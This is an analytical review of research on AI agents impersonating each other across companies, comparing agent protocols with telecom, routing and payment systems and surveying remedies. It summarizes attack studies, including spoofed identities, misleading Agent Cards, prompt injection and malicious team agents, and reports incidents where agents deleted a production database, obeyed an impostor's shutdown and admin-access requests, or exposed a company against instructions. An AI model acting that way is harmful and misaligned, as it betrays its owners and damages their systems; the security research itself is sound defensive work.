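In Maria's booking, every agent was the one it claimed to be, but an impostor could pose as the broker or the hotel. Evidence about this danger comes in four grades. A threat list names attacks that somebody thinks are possible. A specification check shows whether a protocol's rules prevent them. A laboratory test shows whether an attack works on running software, and an incident shows that somebody used one against a real organization. Most of the research so far belongs to the first three grades.

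### Threat lists and specifications

Zou and colleagues, who designed the InterSAGE identity card, list six threats to agents. The first is an agent that falsely claims to come from a trusted developer or to have certain abilities. Another is that agents from different organizations can't verify each other. Zou and colleagues argue that real incidents support the list, citing more than 824 malicious add-ons for agents and over 30,000 agent installations exposed to the internet. Neither of these problems is a case of one company's agent posing as another's.

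In *AgentRFC*, published in March, Zheng and Zhang (2026) turned the written specifications of five protocols into formal models to check what the protocols' rules allow. A program then searched each model for a sequence of permitted steps that would break one of 11 security properties. A violation shows that the model can break the property, but the models had only two or three agents, so passing doesn't guarantee safety in a larger system.

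The properties cover most of what the previous sections asked of a protocol:

- **Identity:** Agents have verifiable identities, their descriptions are cryptographically tied to them, and their credentials end with the session.
- **Authority:** Delegation can't add authority, sensitive actions need explicit consent, and outside text can't change an agent's core instructions.
- **Operation:** Messages and sessions have complete definitions, errors lead to the safest behavior, and every action leaves a record.
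- **Combination:** The other properties still hold when somebody connects two protocols.

Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and property. They have not yet published the full grid, because some findings are still going through private disclosure to the developers. They do give a coarser comparison of MCP, A2A, ANP and ACP, another agent protocol. All four fully specify encrypted connections, and A2A and ACP also fully define their message formats. None of the four is complete on sessions, identity, consent or record-keeping. (The ANP result is hard to interpret, because Zheng and Zhang expand the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describe a less developed system than the one in earlier sections.)

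A violation doesn't always mean that developers broke a rule. Most of the A2A examples concern matters on which the specification has no rule, such as consent and limits on delegation, and a company can add its own rules. In one MCP case, the specification does require servers to clean tool output before a model reads it, but the official software did no cleaning when Zheng and Zhang examined it.

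Connecting protocols made them less safe. In five models of combined systems, 20 of 21 safety conditions failed. For example, a request that needs the user's consent under one protocol could pass through another that has no consent step.

### False identities in the laboratory

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, ran the clearest test of impersonation. They mainly tested the official server for CORAL, a protocol that lets agents form teams and pay each other through a blockchain. They tried 50 times to join a session under an invented agent identity and succeeded every time. In a separate test, the server accepted the wrong private key in all 50 trials, as long as the session number was right. An intruder could then read the session's messages.

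The same server rejected every altered or replayed message, so these intruders could listen to messages but had not shown that they could send them. Louck and colleagues left open whether someone could combine the weaknesses to do both. They blame the server's software rather than CORAL's design, because the server received the key and the identity but did not check them.

Their comparison with other protocols is much weaker. They tested ACP on a simulation they had set up to check signatures only partially, and they didn't test A2A at all. They judged A2A from earlier papers, counted 12 "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and gave it the worst score of the three. That ranking is little evidence of how A2A behaves in practice.

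Louck and colleagues also write that spoofing succeeds "up to 70%" of the time when agents are looking for each other, citing *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). But that survey's discussion of agent spoofing gives no success rate. In its one experiment with A2A, two agents, one of them malicious, offered to book a flight. Over 20 trials, the client sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. After the malicious agent's description became more self-promotional, the client always chose it. The malicious agent used its own name throughout, so this was false advertising rather than impersonation. The 70% can't be treated as a measured rate until someone identifies the experiment behind it.

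The evidence on whether authentication helps is better. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a medical reimbursement system built on A2A, in which a client's request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its requests. The system rejected all 100 attempts to impersonate a sender, and the full set of security checks typically took about five milliseconds. Because the attempts all used one kind of forgery, they show that the check works consistently against that kind, but not whether it would catch others. The participants also had each other's public keys from the start, so the experiment didn't test how strangers would find out whose key to trust, which is the difficult part.

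In another test, the hospital's agent dishonestly raised an approved payment from €120 to €9,000, using only keys it legitimately held. The altered request still passed the signature and authorization checks. All the participants that handled the approval used the same secret key to protect it, so the insurer couldn't tell who had written the amount. Separate signatures from each party, as in the signed permissions described earlier, would have exposed the change.

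### When the attacker has valid credentials

Liu, Gai and colleagues studied dishonest participants on a larger scale in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, a benchmark from October 2026. Their attacker is a member of the team. It never steals or forges a credential, and misuses only what its role lets it publish or send.

The researchers wrote 975 pairs of simulated tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, each involving 3 to 11 participants. The two tasks in a pair differed only in one detail, which the attacker controlled. A third of the pairs used A2A, a third ANP, and a third BCS, in which a central service coordinates the agents. BCS comes from Ant Group, where several of the researchers work. They ran every pair with each of three models, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

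In one finance task, a coordinator needs to find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. The first step of the attack counts as successful once the malicious agent is chosen to provide that information. Harm follows only if the agent handling the payments believes the answer instead of checking the records.

The 13 kinds of attack fall into five groups. Each range below covers nine combinations of protocol and model, and the last column counts only attacks whose first step worked.

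| Risk group | What goes wrong | First step worked | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (2 kinds) | The wrong agent gets a role, or the system attributes an action to the wrong agent | 78.0–100% | 60.0–100% |
| Capability (3) | An agent overstates its abilities, a limit on them gets lost, or its work goes beyond what it advertised | 91.3–100% | 80.7–100% |
| Routing (3) | The wrong agent does the work, the wrong audience sees it, or the task takes an unauthorized turn | 48.3–99.8% | 72.5–100% |
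| Content (3) | An agent accepts a claim as fact, acts on it, or stores it for later use | 78.7–100% | 7.1–98.7% |
| Validity (2) | An agent reuses something that is out of date or belongs to another task | 48.0–100% | 42.6–100% |

The first-step figures overstate the danger. In the content group, for instance, the first step counts as successful once the misleading text reaches its recipient, and delivering text is what a messaging protocol is supposed to do. The harm figures are more useful, and they are still high. On average, a successful first step led to harm 76.1% of the time with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.2% with MiniMax-M3 and 87.9% with GLM-5.2.

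An attack can also have a low rate in one column and a high rate in the other. On ANP and BCS, attackers misdirected a task 48% to 67% of the time, and at least 92.7% of those cases led to harm. Misleading content on ANP reached its target at least 89% of the time but caused harm in fewer than 20% of those cases. On A2A, it caused harm about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP verifies the sender without giving its answer any authority, so later agents ask for evidence. But A2A doesn't give a sender's answer any authority either, so the difference may come from how the team connected each protocol to the agents.

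The evidence is also limited because the harm was simulated, and the model that ran the agents judged some of the outcomes, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The paper's 99.5% completion rate for A2A is also hard to reconcile with its design. With 50 identity tasks per protocol and model, a single unfinished pair would lower the rate to 98%. Some tasks may have run more than once.

Agents stopped some attacks without added defenses by rechecking the task's requirements, refusing actions that lacked evidence of permission, or writing small programs to test a suspicious answer. Liu and colleagues then added a guard that checks whether an agent has authority over what it is about to influence. For example, the guard can let the payment agent read a message but stop it from treating the message as an approval.

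On 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced first-step success from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. It helped most on A2A, where the harm rate fell from 72.2% to 20.1%, and least on ANP, where it fell from 53.5% to 46.5%. On BCS, the guard blocked every misdirected task, probably because all traffic goes through one service. With the guard, agents finished about 95% of task pairs instead of nearly all of them, and only 77% in BCS's capability group.

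### Why a verified sender can still mislead

Prompt injection can get an AI agent to use its own legitimate access to carry out whatever instructions a message contains. A router, by contrast, applies fixed rules to an announcement, so a false one can send traffic to the wrong place but can't give the router a new goal. Similarly, a validly signed robocall may fool the person who answers, but the phone exchange only connects the call. Routers sometimes fail on unexpected input, as they did with the malformed announcement of May 2025, but a manufacturer can fix that kind of bug. Prompt injection has no equally simple fix, because a language model takes in information and instructions as the same kind of text.

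Even a correctly signed Agent Card can mislead a client before any work begins. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten kinds of manipulation, which influence the client's choice of agent, misrepresent what an agent does, or help a bad card get past inspection.

The researchers also built a screening tool that combines fixed rules with a language model acting as judge. On real cards that they had altered, the best judge caught 97.0% of the manipulations and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. That would be accurate enough to help, but if only one card in a hundred were malicious, nearly two-thirds of the flagged cards would be harmless. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, since nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks on a second set of invented cards. Some of the attacks target the judge itself, which has to read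 the same untrusted text.

It is less clear whether models give proper weight to a verified identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, describes a suggestive example in which somebody on the chat service Discord changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent checked the account's ID and refused to obey. The impostor opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion. This time it relied on the name and tone, and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. The agent was evidently able to check who was speaking but didn't do so reliably. This is a single case, and the impostor posed as the agent's owner rather than as another company's agent.

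In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, agents sometimes refused an operation because it lacked a verifiable signature or token. That is sensible, but a signature doesn't authorize a payment, and a dishonest partner could more easily mislead an agent that gives signatures too much weight.

A good experiment would separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the request. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) does this for a single agent by comparing how often a model carries out an unwanted task when the real user asks for it and when the request is planted in a tool's output. The attacker couldn't forge the hidden markers that separate tool output from the rest of the conversation, so the model had the information it needed to tell the planted text from a user's request. For agents at different companies, researchers could send the same message from a verified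 partner and from a stranger claiming to be that partner. If the model responded the same way to both, verifying the sender would protect the company only where ordinary software enforced the result.

### Finding real incidents

These studies were designed to test software or describe dangers, not to look for victims, so they can't show how often one company's agent has passed as another's in ordinary business. In their discussion of spoofing, Kong and colleagues come closest to a real event with a flaw at SSL.com, a certificate authority. A weakness in its email checks could have let an attacker get a genuine certificate for somebody else's domain. With it, a false agent could have posed as another company's A2A server. The flaw was in the web's certificate system, though, and was not an attack on an agent.

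Websites are probably a better place to look for false identities. Some companies publish the network addresses their AI crawlers use, so a website can count visitors that claim to be one of those crawlers but connect from other addresses. Such a count would measure false claims on the open web, though a program that uses a crawler's name to get past a website's filters is not necessarily deceiving another agent.

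Impersonation between agents that do business with each other might not become public for at least three reasons. The first is that there is still little to attack. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may also use A2A through private connections that this search would miss, but those are mostly between partners that already know each other.

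Companies may also fail to detect impersonation. Liu and colleagues gave an AI model the records of attacks that had caused harm and asked it to name the agent responsible. They scored it on a scale that rewards finding culprits and penalizes false accusations. It scored 20.0% with the records that A2A normally produces, zero with ANP's and 69.0% with BCS's. The A2A records showed which messages agents had exchanged, but did not reliably show why the system had chosen a particular agent or which later decision relied on its answer. When the researchers added those links, the A2A score rose to 100%. Zheng and Zhang found that none of the protocols they compared requires a complete record of this kind, so a company that pays a false supplier may mistake the fraud for an ordinary order that went wrong.

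A company that discovers the fraud may keep it private to protect its reputation or because it is still in a dispute with the other side. This explanation is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than low use and poor records. Phone operators were in a similar position with SS7. Citizen Lab could count tracking attempts only because a firewall company shared its logs, and a similar count for agents would require the companies that carry or filter their traffic to share theirs.

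## Where does the comparison with telecom and routing hold, and where does it fail?

Nobody has yet counted real attacks in which one company's agent impersonated another's, so forecasts about them rest largely on comparisons with older networks. The most developed comparison comes from the phone industry. In *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*, a talk at an ITU workshop in Geneva in March, Chris Wendt (2026) proposed the certificate system behind caller ID as a possible model for identifying AI agents. Wendt's employer, Somos, describes him as one of the system's principal architects. Somos administers the North American phone numbering plan and sells authentication and identity services, so it could gain business if agents adopted a similar system.

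Wendt argues mainly that a certificate "is only as meaningful as the accountability of the entity holding it". In caller ID, each certificate can be traced to a phone company that a regulator can punish, and the phone number's country code shows which country's regulator that is. Wendt thinks an agent's identity should likewise be traceable to an accountable person or company and show whose law applies. He also recommends making the arrangements international from the start, because signed caller ID still crosses borders only between the United States and Canada.

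The American record supports this only in part. Investigators could identify Lingo as the company that vouched for the fake Biden calls, but the STI-GA has almost never responded to false attestations by revoking a company's right to sign calls. Identifying the responsible company helps only if someone acts on that information. Agents also have no equivalent of a country code; a Spanish company, for example, can run an agent under a .com name on a server in Singapore. Wendt is fairly modest in his own conclusion, suggesting the phone model as a reference for agents that call and text people, and "potentially more broadly".

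*SS7 Was the First Agent Trust Crisis*, by a pseudonymous developer called Pico, makes a bolder comparison while promoting an agent-credential product. Its main example is an agent that used a developer's unrestricted access to delete a company's production database and backups in nine seconds. That agent had too much authority, which is a different problem from SS7's, where strangers could track phones by posing as trusted members of the network.

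Others accept only part of the comparison. Yu (2026) would use RPKI in *Network Trust Framework for AI Agents*, an IETF draft from China's national internet registry, but warns that proof of who may announce an address block does not identify an agent using one of those addresses. No detailed published case against the comparison has turned up, so the objections must come mostly from evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

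### The argument, step by step

Wendt and Pico do not set out their reasoning formally, but a forecast based on the phone and routing histories needs roughly these premises:

1. Agents belonging to many independent organizations will send each other consequential requests.
2. Strong authentication will be optional.
3. Its costs and benefits will fall on different parties.
4. Under these conditions, abuse grows faster than protection.

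Consequential requests between agents are still mostly a forecast. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a check of 22,341 web hosts connected with companies that offer software interfaces, which ought to be early adopters. Only 65 providers had an Agent Card. Several of the best-formed cards pointed to MCP servers instead of A2A agents, apparently because companies wanted a standard file describing their software and the Agent Card was the best-known one.

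Agents already use other companies' tools on a much larger scale. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers. Of the 119 OAuth servers it examined, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. Servers like these can reach private data and online accounts.

The evidence on **optional authentication** is strong. Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 41% had no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold anything sensitive, but one was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and addresses. All 119 servers in the detailed study had at least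 one flaw in how they used OAuth.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 MCP servers it tested in July, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the difference doesn't show that OAuth became less common. In A2A, signatures on agent cards are optional too.

**Split costs and benefits.** Whether the comparison holds here depends on the check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies running tools would pay for stronger controls while others further up the chain benefited, as happened with email authentication. That seems right for checks that protect a distant party. For example, the broker in Maria's hotel booking would pay to keep careful records of who delegated what, and Maria would get the evidence.

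But when the repair shop orders a brake part on credit, the supplier loses money if the order is fake, so it has good reason to check who is ordering. Phone operators had much less reason to act because they did not bear the losses from diverted login codes. Organizations using agents therefore start with more incentive to authenticate a direct customer than phone operators had, but with about as little incentive to protect a long chain.

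Even if the first three premises are all true, abuse may not outrun protection. The Domain Name System (DNS) is a counterexample. Independent organizations depend on each other's records, and signatures are optional and often unchecked. Yet forged DNS answers have never troubled ordinary people as much as robocalls have. One reason is that when a forged answer sends a browser to the wrong server, HTTPS requires a certificate that the impostor usually can't produce. Attackers need a profitable opening that no other layer closes, and HTTPS closes some of the same openings for agents.

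The designers of agent protocols have also reacted faster than those of routing protocols did. MCP had no authentication requirement for remote servers when it came out in November 2024, and its maintainers added OAuth less than five months later. In routing, fifteen years passed between MAI's accident and the first RPKI standard. The many open MCP servers in 2026 show that deploying the rules takes longer than writing them, but attackers may still have much less time before defenses are in place than they had in routing.

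### What agents have that phone networks lacked

The internet took decades to accumulate its security layers, as *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) points out, and agents can use them immediately. Yet Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group, says in an ITU article that the world has "absolutely no model" for securing agents in an interoperable way. His claim is too strong for a connection between two agents, where web standards already work across suppliers, but it is reasonable when authority passes through several companies.

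Web certificates also depend partly on routing. A certificate authority commonly tests whether an applicant controls a domain by contacting the domain over the internet, and a hijacker who diverts that traffic may pass the test. APNIC's *Latest BGP hijack targets hosting software vendor* describes an attack on the software company Softaculous in which a hijack let the attacker get a fraudulent certificate and distribute a malicious update. An agent relying on that certificate would have received no HTTPS warning.

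Software is easier to update than phone switches. MCP's maintainers revised its login rules three times in just over a year, while the NCSC considered changing SS7 impractical. But a new specification doesn't update software that is already running. A2A changed the standard address for Agent Cards in version 0.3, and Lane found 15 of the 65 cards still at the old address, where a client following the current rules would not look.

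A few platforms could spread a check quickly by turning it on for all their customers. The big cloud companies could do this for A2A, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a program that recognizes agents by their Web Bot Auth signatures. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which the signer describes its identity, purpose and keys. But Padilla notes that popular hosting services, by default, give new MCP servers public addresses without requiring a login.

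Agents can also question a message that passes its checks, which a router can't do. *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (Pereira, Sherry and Thaker, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated network and replayed the 2022 Celer Bridge hijack, in which the false route passed origin validation. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and GLM 5.2 rejected it. They noticed that some supporting registry entries were unverified and that a small hosting company was unlikely to carry Amazon's traffic. Amazon's agent also denied having authorized the entry the hosting company relied on. Agents using Qwen 2.5 accepted the route because its origin was valid.

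This is encouraging, but the simulated Amazon had an honest agent available to answer questions, and a real victim might not have one. Judgment can also go wrong. In another simulation, GLM 5.2 mistook a flood of well-meant requests for an attack and exposed the company behind them, despite instructions to keep such details private.

### What makes agents harder to police

Joining the phone network took equipment, a partner willing to connect, and usually a license, while an agent needs little more than a web address. Padilla confirmed 464 MCP servers in one scan and found that 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments, but their owners evidently had little to lose by abandoning them. Cutting off a phone company causes the people behind it some expense and delay, even if they eventually return under another name, whereas the people behind a banned agent could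 return the same afternoon.

Agents also act quickly. Wendt argues that human labor used to limit the scale of fraud and that AI removes this limit. Suppose a stolen credential works for an hour before its owner revokes it. A person placing a false order every two minutes can place 30 in that time, while an agent placing one every second can place 3,600. Revocation that was fast enough for people may be far too slow for agents, unless the receiver limits how much one customer can order.

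Verified senders can manipulate agents, too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues reviewed the 310 public Agent Cards they had found and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The publisher of the malicious card wrote that an agent called Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The publisher was promoting itself under its own name, so a valid signature would not have prevented the manipulation.

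Finally, companies will connect agents to older systems, and to each other's login systems, through gateways. King (2026) includes gateways in a proposed design for communication between organizations. Yu proposes similar hubs but warns that someone who took one over could issue false assurances, reroute traffic and suppress records. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a related danger, in which a hostile agent persuades another to accept a less secure message format for the sake of compatibility. This resembles how phone trackers switched between Diameter and SS7, except that the hostile agent needs its target to agree to the change.

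### Six predictions

The histories suggest six predictions, each of which depends on a condition. The prediction about lent identities has already partly come true, since people often give agents their own passwords. Pico cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organizations used shared keys for their agents. This is lending rather than renting, and no market like the one for Global Titles is known.

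| Prediction | Historical basis | Agent evidence so far | Strongest reason to doubt it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If partners accept unprotected connections, optional checks go unused | Operators left Diameter's protections off | Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 41% of MCP servers | Many open servers have nothing to protect | Most agents that take orders or payments use the optional checks before a platform or law requires them |
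| If some identities get better treatment, their holders rent or lend them | British operators leased out Global Titles | People lend agents their own access | New identities are cheap, so few people may need to rent one | Repeated audits of approved agents find almost none carrying strangers' requests |
| If receivers require signatures, harmful requests arrive validly signed | The Celer Bridge route passed its check, and scam calls got level A | In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, attackers did harm without forging credentials | Agents may reject suspicious requests, as most did for Pereira and colleagues | Investigators trace most fraud against such receivers to forged signatures |
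| If gateways accept requests without proof, abuse gathers there | Caller ID signatures disappear at older switches | Warnings, but no counted incidents | A gateway sees all the traffic, so it can be the best place for a check | Gateways have no more incidents per request than direct connections |
| If adoption costs small firms nearly as much as large ones, large firms adopt first and a long tail lags | The seven largest US carriers sign about 85% of their traffic, and the rest about 20% | Engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon are designing request signatures | Small firms can get new checks automatically from their platforms | Small firms sign their agents' cards and requests as early and as often as large ones |
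| If companies have contracts only with their neighbors, the first hop is secure long before the whole chain | Almost nobody uses BGPsec, which signs every step of a route | A2A identifies the caller but not the parties behind it | Standards for passing on authority exist, and a large payment company could require them | Orders crossing three or more companies routinely carry proof of every handover |

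The prediction about chains looks strongest because it follows from incentives that agents share with the older networks. Checking a whole path also takes more coordination. APNIC (2026) notes that operators must upgrade their routers, not just publish ASPA records, before they can check routing announcements against those records.

The prediction about large firms is less certain than it looks. Cloudflare was among the companies whose Agent Cards failed Lane's test, while Phish.in, an archive of recordings by the band Phish, passed. Lane's test has problems, and a correct card doesn't make an agent secure, but large companies clearly don't always implement a new standard carefully.

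The prediction about gateways has the least direct evidence. The guard in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues worked well on BCS, which suggests that a gateway might reduce abuse if it refuses requests that lack proof, but would attract abuse if it passes them on as trusted.

### Protocols that did better

SS7, BGP and caller ID are well known for failing, so they can't show how often weak authentication leads to abuse. A fairer study would first list all the protocols that connected independent organizations in some period and how each handled identity, and only then look up what happened to them. No such study has turned up. The list would include card payments and interbank messaging, which have done better than those three.

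Card payments connect millions of shops with thousands of banks, most of which have never dealt with each other. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on a card, but for years American banks and shops put off switching to chips, which produce a new code for each purchase. In October 2015, the card networks began generally charging counterfeit losses in American shops to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted chips. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at the shops that had switched. Some fraud moved to online purchases, where the shop can't read the chip.

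Banks in different countries send each other payment instructions through Swift, a member-owned cooperative that began operating in 1977. Members authenticate their messages and can choose which other banks may send them instructions. In Swift's best-known failure, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and sent 35 payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asking for almost $1 billion. The instructions passed authentication because they came through the member bank's own system. The New York bank carried out five of them, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Swift later set compulsory security controls for its members.

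In both systems, an organization writes binding rules for everyone and can exclude those who break them. Card networks can also decide who bears a loss, which gave shops and banks a reason to upgrade before all the others had. No organization has that power over everyone who uses A2A. A payment company could gain it over agents that spend money.

The closest older match to the repair shop's order may be AS2, a standard for sending signed and encrypted business documents, such as purchase orders, over the web. Trading partners usually exchange certificates in advance, much as A2A users exchange credentials. In 2002 Walmart told its suppliers to use AS2, which gave those that wanted to keep its business a strong reason to comply. AS2 has no well-known history of forged orders, though companies seldom publicize that kind of fraud. Like SS7, these successes are hand-picked, so they can't supply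 a failure rate. But if most agents end up trading with companies where their owners already have accounts, AS2 may be a better guide to their future than the phone network.

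## What could make authentication spread faster among AI agents?

Card networks made American shops pay for counterfeit fraud if they had not adopted chips, and Walmart told its suppliers to use AS2. Nobody has that much power over all the companies now connecting their agents. Pressure could still come from the makers of agent software, large platforms and buyers, liability rules, registries, and governments.

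### Safer settings from the start

In January 2017, criminals wiped tens of thousands of databases running on MongoDB, a popular free program, and left ransom notes. Older versions could accept connections from anywhere on the internet, without a password, unless the owner changed the settings. In late 2017, MongoDB's developers made new installations accept connections only from their own machine until the owner chose otherwise.

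The maintainers of the official A2A and MCP software could similarly make new servers refuse all requests until the developer chooses a login method or explicitly declares the server public. The maintainers would do most of the work, and developers would lose a few minutes. Ordinary users need this even more than companies do. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo write that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep giving agents their passwords.

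Some products are starting to include identity controls for agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional hardware monitoring. But, as Padilla noted, popular hosting services still don't require a login by default.

New defaults don't change software that is already running, but many MCP servers last only days, and their replacements can start with the newer settings. A developer in a hurry can still turn a check off, but will at least know that it is off. Defaults can also require too many approvals. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue", in which users who get constant approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

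### Turning away unidentified agents

A large platform or buyer can refuse requests from agents that don't prove who runs them, much as Google and Yahoo did with bulk email. For example, a supermarket chain could require this proof from its suppliers' agents. The suppliers would bear most of the cost, since they would have to add signatures or lose the chain's business.

Web Bot Auth could provide the signatures. The charter of the IETF group developing it set targets of April 2026 for submitting the main specifications and August for an operating guide. It also requires the group to consider the burden on websites and bot operators, and the effects on the openness of the web.

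That last concern is justified, because a company that checks agents' identities can use the check to exclude competitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts disguised as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access they do, and accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has a fair interest in knowing which visitors are agents, but it also has its own shopping assistant and could gain from keeping others out.

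A platform could reduce this danger by accepting any credential that meets an open standard and applying the same published rules to its own agents. It has little reason to do so voluntarily, so competition authorities would probably have to require it.

### Making someone pay for false orders

Suppose a supplier's average order is $500 and one order in 500 is fake. Fake orders cost an average of $1 for every order received. If checking an order costs 10 cents and the checks stop all the fakes, a supplier that bears the whole loss will pay for them. But a supplier that bears only 5% of the loss would save just 5 cents per order, so it will skip them. A rule that shifts more of the loss to the supplier can therefore change its decision without requiring any particular technology.

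One such rule would make an organization responsible for everything sent with its credential. The travel company in Maria's hotel booking would be responsible for every request signed with its key, so it would have good reason to guard the key and limit what its agents can do. Companies can agree to this by contract, and legislators or courts could impose it where no contract exists.

Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two companies' software form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The act helps less when a thief sends an order in a company's name, because it attributes an electronic record to a company only if the record was the company's own act. According to Kotz, industry coalitions have requested better records, but those wouldn't settle who pays for such an order either.

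Strict liability would also punish victims of theft. A thief who copied the repair shop's key could leave the shop owing for thousands of brake parts within an hour. The shop might then stop using agents. A fairer rule would cap the shop's loss and end its liability once it reported the theft. The supplier would also bear some of the loss if it accepted thousands of identical orders from a small repair shop, since only the supplier could see them arriving.

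### How payment schemes bind a purchase to permission

Payment companies have gone furthest in working out these details. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 other organizations. The protocol is open and can work alongside A2A and MCP. It centers on the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the customer has agreed to.

In the version published in 2025, a purchase could happen in two ways. If Maria is present, the hotel signs an offer for a particular room at $180. Her phone shows her the offer, and she approves it by signing with a key stored on the phone. If she is away, she signs a broader mandate in advance, such as one to book a room in Lisbon on 3 March for at most $200, and her agent can buy within those limits. In both cases the card network and her bank receive a separate mandate, which states that an agent was involved and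 whether she was present.

AP2's designers expected early participants to keep hand-picked lists of the agents and businesses they trusted, which did not solve the problem of how to trust strangers. They hoped to replace the lists later with checks made at the time of each transaction.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. The agent signs its web requests in the format that Web Bot Auth uses. Each signature expires quickly and covers the shop's web address, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop. The shop gets the agent's public key from a directory that Visa runs.

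A related Visa program, Intelligent Commerce, handles the customer's permission. Maria would register her card, confirm her identity to Visa, and set instructions such as a spending limit. The agent would receive a payment token instead of her card number, and Visa would check the purchase against her instructions. The hotel would have to trust Visa that she agreed. With AP2, a business that receives her mandate can check her signature itself, if it has reason to trust her key.

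Neither scheme creates a complete new set of rules for losses. AP2 is meant to supply evidence and lets the payment networks decide who pays. The table shows how existing American card rules would probably apply.

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief paid online with Maria's credit card details | Usually the hotel, or her bank if the bank had authenticated the payment; US law caps her share at $50 |
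| The hotel took the money but had no room | The hotel, once Maria disputes the charge |
| Maria approved the exact room and later regretted it | Maria |
| The agent chose a badly located room within her limits | Maria, unless the travel company promised to compensate her |
| The agent spent $500 despite a $200 limit | Unsettled, though a signed limit would strengthen Maria's case |

The overspending case is unsettled because US law treats use of a credit card as unauthorized only if the person who used it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Maria gave her agent some authority, and she may have benefited by staying in the room. Congress wrote this definition decades before AI agents existed. A signed mandate would at least prove what limit she set, and it would be much better evidence than her memory of a conversation with a chatbot.

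### Registries that can revoke

A payment network can remove a shopping agent from its directory, but many agents never make payments. A more general registry would check which company is behind an agent, issue a credential and withdraw it after serious misuse.

A worldwide system of company identifiers used in finance could be a starting point. The G20 governments backed it after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) now oversees it. GLEIF accredits local issuers, which check a company's official registration and give it a 20-character code for a fee. GLEIF has also developed a digital credential that ties this code to cryptographic keys. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organizations working on verifiable trust for agents, along with FIDO, an industry group for secure logins. A supplier could use such a credential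 to trace the repair shop's agent to a registered business.

Existing agent registries are narrower. Fisher and Galluzzo report that many technology vendors are building registries for businesses to manage their agents. Even the US government lacks a common registry. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as calling for digital IDs and acknowledging that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

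A registry can be too lenient, as the STI-GA has been about false attestations. A stricter registry could ruin a small developer by mistake. Fees and paperwork can also shut out honest companies, and Convo fears its calls will be shut out this way.

Milder penalties would help with both problems, because a registry will hesitate to punish anyone if its only penalty is cutting them off. In 2024, Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a certificate authority that had repeatedly broken industry rules. Certificates issued before a November cutoff still worked, so websites had time to switch. An agent registry could similarly stop a company from adding new agents during an investigation, and let the company appeal to someone outside the registry.

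### Laws with deadlines

European banking already has a legal mandate much like the one agents might need. Since September 2019, EU rules have required budgeting apps and other services that access customers' bank accounts to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate. The certificate contains the firm's authorization number, its permitted role and the name of the regulator that authorized it. Banks had to pay for the technical connections, and the firms had to pay for their certificates.

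The same package of rules required stronger customer authentication, but many shops weren't ready, so regulators postponed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020 in the EU and March 2022 in the UK. A legal deadline for agent authentication could also slip.

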